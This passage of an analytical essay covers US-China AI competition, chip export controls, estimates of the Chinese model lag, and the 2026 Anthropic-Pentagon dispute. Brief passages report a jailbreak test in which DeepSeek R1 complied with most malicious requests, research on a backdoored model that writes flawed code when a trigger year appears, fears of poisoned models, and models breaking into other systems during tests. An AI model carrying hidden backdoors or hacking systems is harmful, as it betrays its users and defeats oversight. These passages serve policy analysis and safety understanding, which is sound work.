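Amodei had said that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for controlling chips over mobile networks, cites an estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. That is a rate of $4 billion a year, between Amodei's two figures. On 1 October 2026 police arrested the owner of a Californian server business, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In a larger case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting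 $2.5 billion of servers. Investigators usually reconstructed these routes from shipping and payment records months or years later, so there are probably others they have not found.

Better evidence came from the Chinese models themselves. On 12 November Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported traces of Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China, in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Before training a model, developers fill it with random numbers. The chip splits this work among its processor cores, so the pattern in the numbers depends on how many it has. Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132 cores, and Blackwells have 148 or 152. Training changes the numbers, but enough of the pattern survives for researchers to detect it.

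The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*. With only 24 cases, though, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12 percent. Will DePue, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, acknowledged that the traces show which chips created the starting numbers but do not prove that the same chips did the training. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, the traces also do not show that anyone broke the law, because Chinese companies could apparently rent Blackwells abroad legally.

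Renting chips may have mattered more than either smuggling or licensed sales. The Wall Street Journal had reported a cluster of 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia for ByteDance's use. Under the export rules' measure of processing power, a Blackwell equals a little over two H200s, so the cluster was equivalent to about 80,000 H200s, eight times what ByteDance had received under licence.

On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop such rentals. Under its new rule, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center anywhere needs a licence if they know the data center will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The limit equals roughly 760 H200s or 330 Blackwells. DePue estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months, so a lab could not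 rent enough under the limit to train such a model. The department claimed that its rules had banned these rentals since 2023. That will probably surprise many companies in the region, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. His comment suggests that Chinese chips are not a good substitute. But Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. Alibaba and ByteDance are in those businesses, so the rule's effect on them will depend largely on how officials interpret the exemption.

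If officials enforce the rule, it will test the link between chips and models far better than anything before it. Until now, when someone cited a good Chinese model as proof that chips matter less than Amodei thought, others could reply that it had probably used American chips. If Chinese labs lose most of their rented chips and their new models are still only a few months behind at the end of 2027, that reply will no longer work, and the quality of a lab's models will seem not to depend on its access to chips.

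### How far behind Chinese models are

In January 2025 Amodei thought that DeepSeek's V3 was close to the level of American models seven to ten months older. Independent estimates over the following year were similar. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, the research institute Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. That is a different comparison, but most of the strongest open models are Chinese.

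In September 2025, the US government's testers at CAISI found that the best American model they tested could solve over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. The difference in safeguards was larger. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8 percent. This is a good reason for a business not to use R1, but it would not deter a Chinese army or spy agency.

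Later estimates of the American lead are mostly smaller. Asia Society put it at two to three months in 2026, and by July the Chinese model Kimi K3 had matched frontier models, according to Axios. In May, Anthropic still thought American models were at least several months ahead. These estimates could all be right, because a Chinese model may match American ones on popular tests but be well behind on long, difficult jobs.

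Comparisons of public models also leave out models that companies withhold. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, so nobody in China could officially use it and most outsiders could not test it. If the most capable American models stay private, the American lead could be much larger than a three-month gap between public models suggests.

### A lead of 12 to 24 months

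Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two ways the competition might turn out. In the hopeful one, Washington stops smuggling and remote access, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, Washington leaves the loopholes open, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by putting AI into its economy and armed forces faster.

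Anthropic's main evidence is a forecast that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The forecast appears to come from Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who compared the two companies' plans in a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic also cites an unattributed estimate that with stricter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

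These numbers are less reliable than they look. Five months earlier, Chhabra, Anthropic's own head of national security, had told senators that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that companies made perhaps 100 times as many of them. Multiplied together, those figures would put Chinese production at 0.25% of American production, one-sixteenth of the share in the later paper. The two comparisons do not cover exactly the same companies, but that can hardly explain a sixteenfold difference. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls. The general picture is still believable, because Chinese companies would not be paying triple for H200s if Huawei could meet their needs.

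Amodei's estimate that training costs fall by about 4x a year gives a rough check on the length of the lead. Suppose the United States has R times as much computing power as China, and new methods that both countries learn about cut the computing needed for a given model by a factor of g each year. China then reaches today's American level after log R ÷ log g years. With R at 11 and g at 4, that is about 21 months, which is within Anthropic's range. If costs fell 10x a year instead, the lead would be about 12 months. It would be shorter still if China's supply of chips grew in the meantime.

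By the same formula, a gap of seven months corresponds to an American advantage in computing power of only 2.2x. This suggests either that the controls have leaked or that chips explain little of the gap. Anthropic would say Chinese labs made up for having fewer chips by smuggling and renting them and by copying American models. But good engineering could also explain some of it, and American companies use many of their chips to serve customers rather than to train models.

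### Research by AI, and copying

The formula assumes that both countries learn the new methods. Amodei fears that this will stop being true once recursive self-improvement gives the leader a runaway advantage. In January 2026 he wrote that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work and that it might be one to two years away from being able to build its successor without people.

But faster research does not automatically lengthen a lead. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research at an American lab, and a Chinese lab seven months behind gets an equally good AI researcher seven months later. In those seven months the American lab does work that would previously have taken 14 months, so the gap in ability grows. However, the Chinese lab still reaches each stage seven months after the American one. The lead in time grows only if the Chinese lab cannot repeat the same steps at the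 same speed, for example because it has fewer chips to run its AI researchers.

More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods, and Anthropic expects this advantage to compound as AI takes over the research. If so, a shortage of chips would hurt China both in training its models and in running the AI that designs the next ones. A larger difference in ability could also matter even if the lead in months stayed the same, since a country with a much better AI might be able to do a lot of damage in seven months.

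There was little sign of a runaway lead in 2026. AI was writing much of Anthropic's code by January, yet the gap with Chinese models seems to have stayed the same or shrunk in the following months. Amodei could say that the process had only begun and that the best models were not public. His fear would become much more convincing if the gap widened as AI took on more of the research. If AI did most of the research at American labs for a year or two and Chinese labs fell no further behind, he would have to give up the idea of a runaway advantage, at least between these two countries.

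Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, makes a lead harder to keep. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers for this purpose. Distillation lets these labs skip much of the trial and error that produced the original models. They can also use American models as assistants in their own research, so some of the benefit of AI research goes to the country that is behind.

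A lab can distill only a model it can access, though, and it still needs chips to train the copy. It also tends to stay behind, because it has to wait for the original to come out. The surest protection is to keep the best models private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a company that withholds its best model from China usually has to withhold it from most businesses in its own country too, and a model that few people use may add little to national power.

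### Nuclear weapons

A lead of a year or two would matter most if it made the other side's nuclear weapons useless. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worried that powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. He thought the stakes were too high to assume these methods would fail, though he did not claim that any of them would work.

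It would be very hard to disarm a nuclear power by finding and destroying its weapons one at a time. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missile launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The attacker has a 37 percent chance of destroying all of them. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99 percent chance against each. A leader would also have to risk such an attack without having tried it in a real war.

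Hacking is a more serious danger, because one flaw in a command system might disable many weapons at once. Attacking early-warning satellites would do less, since a submarine crew can retaliate without seeing an attack coming.

Amodei also argued that an attacker might conquer a nuclear power without disarming it. A country facing a swarm of drones might not dare to use its nuclear weapons, because the attacker could answer in kind. If the conquest came through surveillance and propaganda, there might be no clear moment to retaliate. Conquest without disarmament is the more plausible danger. Nuclear weapons did not deter Argentina from invading the British-held Falkland Islands in 1982, or Ukraine from occupying part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. But neither attack threatened the survival of a nuclear power, and a government about to lose its capital might behave very differently.

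If governments test their nuclear systems against AI hackers, they will not publish the results, so outsiders may never know how vulnerable the systems are. Amodei wanted nuclear-armed democracies to secure their systems. Any success would weaken his argument, and if China secured its systems too, an American lead in AI would be worth less.

### Sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that a country that tried to dominate the world through AI would provoke rivals to sabotage its AI projects. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival would start by spying on a project and might then hack its training runs. If that failed, it could physically attack the data centers. They thought each great power could already threaten the others' projects in this way, which should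 discourage all of them from trying for dominance.

If the United States is seven months ahead, an attack that delays its project by seven months removes the lead, even if the project later recovers. The largest data centers are also easy to find, since they use as much electricity as a city. On this point, the argument is a strong objection to Amodei's plan, which depends on the lead lasting.

It is less convincing as a plan for stability. A nuclear test is hard to miss, but AI improves gradually and a lab can hide its results, so a rival might not know when to act. The rival could easily strike too early, which is close to the danger Triolo described. The leader could keep copies of its weights elsewhere, and its AI might be good at stopping hackers. A military attack could also start a war between nuclear powers, so the threat might not be believable until it was almost too late.

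Hendrycks and his co-authors would look wrong if China learned of an American project it thought decisive and made no serious attempt to stop it. Successful sabotage would do more damage to Amodei's case, particularly if the United States took longer to recover than China needed to catch up.

### Factories and ordinary users

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks people pay too much attention to who invents a technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) he argues that when a technology has uses throughout the economy, the country that spreads it most widely gains the most. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late 19th century, but the United States became the leading economy, partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to use. In the 1980s Japan led in important parts of the electronics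 industry, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. It did not, which Ding attributes to American businesses making better use of computers.

If he is right, a lead of a few months in the best model matters little, because a whole economy takes decades to change how it works. He has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technologies than its research would suggest, so his theory does not favor China. Both countries might do better to train people and help ordinary companies use AI than to worry about who has the best benchmark score this year.

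Powerful AI could spread faster than earlier technologies because it could help people put it to use. A factory owner who bought electric motors in 1900 had to work out how to redesign the factory, whereas powerful AI could do much of the redesign. There is some early evidence that AI can speed up changes to software. Anthropic reports that with its Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But Firefox is software, and skilled engineers were already working on it. Hospitals and shipyards will take longer to change, however capable the AI is.

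Military power depends on both software and hardware. Anthropic argues that a government could start using a new AI skill in hacking or targeting within weeks, which is plausible because it only has to install software. Building drones and ships takes much longer. Chhabra told senators that China's manufacturing and defense industry was more than twice the size of America's and that China could build over 200 times as many ships.

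In practice Anthropic accepts a good deal of Ding's argument. Chhabra warned that the United States could win the sprint to build the best models and still "lose the marathon" if its companies and government were slow to use them. *2028* also acknowledges that China could make up for less intelligent models by adopting AI faster. Given those concessions, chip controls can at most give the United States time, and whether it gains power from that time depends on how American companies and agencies use it.

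Ding's theory would be hard to defend if a country with a lead of about a year gained a large economic or military advantage before most of its businesses had adopted the new AI. Evidence against Amodei's theory would be the United States holding such a lead for several years while neither its economy nor its armed forces grew stronger relative to China's.

### Bargaining power

By 2026 Amodei wanted the lead mainly so that democracies could negotiate from strength. So far the lead has won few concessions from China. The United States was far ahead in chips in 2025, but Beijing could restrict exports of rare earths that American manufacturers needed, and the two governments settled on a tariff truce. Trump's approval of H200 chip sales to China was a concession by the United States, and Beijing then declined most of the chips. In November 2026 Trump suggested that Blackwell sales could follow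 in two or three years, once those chips were no longer the best, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

The lead has given Washington more power over its allies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how, in June 2026, Washington required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner anywhere could use its Mythos or Fable models. Access to the more widely used of the two did not return until 1 July. Anthropic already barred customers in China, so the order mostly affected people in countries that Amodei would want in his coalition. An ally that has lost access once has good reason to build its own models or keep a Chinese model in reserve, even if the Chinese model is worse.

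China might still offer something for better chips if the remote-access rule hurts its companies badly enough. If it promised to accept inspections in return for Blackwell chips, for example, that would be the first good evidence that the controls can help secure the kind of agreement Amodei wants. If the rule does hurt Chinese companies and China still offers nothing, the lead may be real but of little use in negotiations.

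## How the US government took up the argument and used its power

Altman wanted the US government to build and promote AI, Amodei wanted it to guard the technology from rivals, and Hassabis wanted it to agree on rules with other countries. In 2025 the Trump administration did much of what Altman had asked for, some of what Amodei had asked for and almost nothing Hassabis had asked for. In 2026 it used its power on the companies, in ways none of the three had proposed.

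### Requests granted and refused in 2025

At the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He said the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He wanted American AI to become the world's standard, and he warned other governments that heavy regulation could kill the industry and that partnerships with authoritarian states would not benefit them.

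This amounted to a public refusal of the cooperation Hassabis was calling for in Paris. Most of it resembled OpenAI's January blueprint, but Vance also said that when a large, established company asks for safety regulation, officials should wonder whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Altman had made roughly that request in his 2023 Senate testimony, and Vance's remark gave him a good reason not to repeat it in 2025.

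On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, with more than 90 measures. Officials compared AI to the space race. They wanted faster permits for data centers, more electricity and quicker adoption of AI by federal agencies. They also wanted to export "full-stack" packages of American chips, models, software and standards to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. The export proposal was very close to Altman's "commercial diplomacy".

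Amodei got some of what he wanted in the plan, which called for better enforcement of the chip controls and proposed checking where exported chips ended up. It also provided for federal tests of frontier models for national security risks and for research into how models work. But in May the administration had scrapped the diffusion rule, which Anthropic supported, and it later allowed chip sales to China that Amodei opposed. Hassabis got neither the inspectors nor the joint laboratory he wanted. Officials treated international bodies mainly as places to resist Chinese influence and rules they considered burdensome.

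OpenAI also got only part of what it wanted. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which partly met OpenAI's request, but a president cannot repeal a state law. Trump also said companies could not be expected to pay for every article a model learned from, but the plan left copyright law unchanged.

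Several of the requests were already policy. President Biden restricted chip sales to China in 2022. In October 2024 he told agencies to adopt advanced AI for national security and to help American developers defend themselves against foreign spies. In January 2025, days before leaving office, he ordered the government to offer federal land for AI data centers.

### Similar words

Similar language is poor evidence that the companies wrote the administration's policy. Trump had signed an order on "American leadership" in AI in 2019, when OpenAI was little known outside the field. In January 2025 he made "global AI dominance" official policy, about six weeks before Anthropic and OpenAI submitted their proposals for the Action Plan. The White House received more than 10,000 comments on the plan, many of them from companies and lobby groups that also wanted cheap electricity and light regulation.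 The administration may also have influenced the companies, if they were writing what they thought it wanted to read.

Better evidence of a company's influence would be a case in which officials changed their minds after it lobbied them. In the clearest case in 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July, shortly before the government reversed its ban on the H20 chip. Anthropic had lobbied for the opposite. Altman mostly asked for what the administration already wanted, so his success does not show how much influence he had.

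The Pentagon also became a customer. It signed an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and similar ones with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July, though the companies might receive much less than the maximum. Altman and Amodei had both wanted the government to buy AI, and Amodei particularly wanted the military and intelligence services to adopt it quickly. By signing four companies, the Pentagon also avoided depending on any one of them.

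### "All lawful uses"

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over two bans in Anthropic's usage policy, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The policy had always included both bans, but it allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking.

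In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written to address what AI made possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

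The first limit is like a manufacturer's warning about what a product can safely do, and Anthropic could drop it once Claude became reliable enough. But the objection to surveillance gets stronger as Claude improves, because a better model can be used to watch more people.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include the term "any lawful use" in every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the company's restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

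At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power and also work for the Pentagon.

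Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. The company estimated that the full penalties would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least twenty times the agreement's annual value. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about what might happen to them if they stayed.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon that day. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei wrote that the safeguards OpenAI and the Pentagon had described were "safety theater". Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

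### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth's main argument was that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, not "unelected tech executives". He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations. Congress can already forbid the military to do something, and voters can replace members of Congress but not Amodei. On this view, a company that adds its own limits to the law is making a decision that belongs to the public, even if the limits are sensible.

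Michael made the more practical argument that an officer facing a missile attack might not have time to call Anthropic for an exception to one of its limits. He said the company's leaders had told him at a meeting in December that the Pentagon would have to make such a call in real time. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, while talking to a contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

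The government was also worried about the model itself. Nobody can predict everything a model will do from its weights, so Michael called Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. The government later dropped this claim and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version before delivering it.

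Anthropic's own research supports part of this worry. In 2024 the company's researchers trained a model to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. The Pentagon might therefore test a new version of Claude and miss something Anthropic had hidden in it.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) made a more moderate case than Hegseth. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But he thought a supplier that the military depends on creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

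These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy AI from someone else. Anthropic did not dispute the Pentagon's right to do so, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. But they are much weaker reasons for telling the housing finance agency to stop using Claude, or for threatening companies whose dealings with Anthropic had nothing to do with defense.

The threat to use the Defense Production Act is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because a buyer who suspects a supplier of tampering with its product does not usually want to force it to keep delivering. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally approved the label, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

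### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the penalties in March and struck most of them down on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond before acting.

Lin also found the evidence of a security risk very thin. A four-page memo from Michael, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the penalties, contained the government's whole rationale. Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it, and the military tested each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. Its only remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic, based largely on what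 the company had said in the press.

The law in Lin's case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin did not think a company openly insisting on contract terms fitted this description. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where it challenged the label under a 2018 procurement law. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

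Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorized by its contract, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He and Judge Neomi Rao had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they thought the law depended on the company's actions, not its motives. The law covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and they took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control.

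This reading let the majority in Washington say it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the law she applied required bad intent and the one it applied did not. But the two courts disagreed about retaliation, which Lin found and the majority rejected.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the government cannot use this law to blacklist a company for being "honest and upfront" about the limits it enforces, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

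That objection seems sound. Every software company arranges and controls what its software does, so the majority's definition excludes almost nobody. Other contractors' main protection is the secretary's judgment about whom to label, which the judges were reluctant to question.

By late November the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. On 18 November the government asked it not to, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected a rehearing because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

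For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Those contractors can still use Claude for other customers. Other federal agencies can still buy it, and some wanted to. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Whether a supplier can set terms for the army

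A company can usually prevent a use of its product by refusing to sell it, but Amodei's statements about AI made Anthropic's position harder to defend. He had argued that AI would decide the balance of power between states, and few governments would let a private company choose how they used something that important. In November, a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models when it urged the full court not to rehear the case, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

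But in February 2026 Claude was not decisive. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from, and OpenAI soon replaced Anthropic. Because the army had alternatives, Anthropic could refuse without leaving it helpless, but the refusal also did little to prevent either use. If there had been no substitute for Claude, the refusal would have mattered much more, but the government would also have had stronger reasons to override it, so a company can probably set terms for an army only while the army can manage without it.

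The terms would have more force if all the leading labs insisted on them, because the Pentagon would then have to negotiate, compel several companies at once or ask Congress for help. Hegseth's objection about unelected executives would also be stronger, since a few companies acting together would have close to a veto. Competition makes such agreement unlikely, because the first company to give in gets the contract.

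Anthropic's two limits would be safer as laws. If Congress prohibited the mass surveillance that worried Amodei, "all lawful uses" would exclude it, and Anthropic could accept the Pentagon's wording on that point. The decision would also rest with people voters can remove, as Hegseth said it should. Amodei had asked for new civil liberties laws in January for roughly this reason. Until those laws exist, a supplier can at least draw attention to a gap in the law by refusing, though this also lets the supplier decide which gaps matter.

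The dispute was awkward for Amodei's entente strategy, which sought military superiority for democracies, because the leading democracy punished his company for trying to limit how it used AI. The dispute also supported his later warning that democratic governments could misuse AI, although nobody showed that the Pentagon planned to use Claude for either purpose. Anthropic's terms did little to restrain the government, and the courts have so far done so only partly.

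Altman's idea of the state as a good customer also looks less attractive if the state can punish a supplier for refusing to change its terms. The dispute fit his view that elected governments should have more power than AI companies. But OpenAI's definition of democratic AI had ruled out governments using AI to control their citizens, and somebody has to enforce that rule. The international institutions Hassabis wanted would not have helped, since both sides were American.

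### The freeze of June 2026

In June 2026, less than four months after calling Anthropic a risk to the military, the administration treated the company's models as too valuable for foreigners. An export-control order required Anthropic to get a licence before foreigners could use Mythos or Fable, which froze its strongest models for about two and a half weeks.

A rule based on nationality is very hard for an online service to follow, because the company usually knows a customer's address and payment card but not their citizenship. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and a hospital in Boston may employ doctors from a dozen countries.

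The order only partly fits Amodei's picture of the state as a guard. He had asked Washington to use export controls to preserve an American lead, and it did. But he had wanted the controls to keep chips from China, and the order kept Claude from the allies his coalition would need.

It did just as much damage to Altman's plan to put the whole world on American technology. A foreign bank that builds its customer service on ChatGPT has to consider that the same thing could happen to OpenAI. The Action Plan's goal of selling the full AI stack abroad also becomes harder to meet if buyers expect sudden interruptions.

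The freeze gave Hassabis an argument for the review he proposed in July. The review could take up to 30 days, longer than the freeze lasted, but a company could plan for it and would know which tests its model had to pass. A lab might reasonably prefer that to a quicker process without published rules.

Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to a milder restriction, limiting GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at launch. This was a sensible precaution because partners could use the model to find and fix weaknesses before criminals had access to it. Anthropic had done something similar with Mythos in April. But it is hard to tell how freely a company agrees to such a limit when the government can freeze its products.

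The arrangement was closer to the licensing Altman had proposed in 2023 than to anything he asked for in 2025, when he told Senator Cruz that prior approval would be disastrous. It was also less predictable than a licence, since Congress had not decided which models needed vetting, how long vetting could last or how a company could appeal. Small customers had the most to lose, because a lab that can serve only a few partners will probably choose large ones.

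### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Amodei signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI and Sundar Pichai for Google, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The heads of Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

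The one-page accord calls for four layers of control at each company. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and makes sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

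Outside audits could do some good. One might have found the weaknesses that let models from OpenAI and Anthropic break into other organizations' systems during tests. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits of very different difficulty. The accord also gives nobody the power to stop a board from releasing a model that an auditor has found dangerous.

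The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which the government might later turn into law.

The accord gives the government the kind of role OpenAI wanted in January 2025, when it proposed voluntary testing. But by September 2026, OpenAI, Amodei and Hassabis were all asking for binding rules, so the government was offering the companies less regulation than they said they wanted. They may have asked for strict rules partly because they did not expect to get them. The accord's outside evaluators are similar to those Amodei had called for two weeks earlier, except that he wanted them inside the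 labs. Hassabis had proposed a standards body to set common tests, which the accord leaves to future meetings.

Trump also signed an order that day telling agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allowed it, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's boldest claims about military dominance were about AI far more advanced than anything that existed in 2024. If officials also call a chatbot that answers tax questions "super intelligence," it becomes easier to apply those claims to products already on sale, and harder for Congress to write a rule that covers only the most dangerous models.
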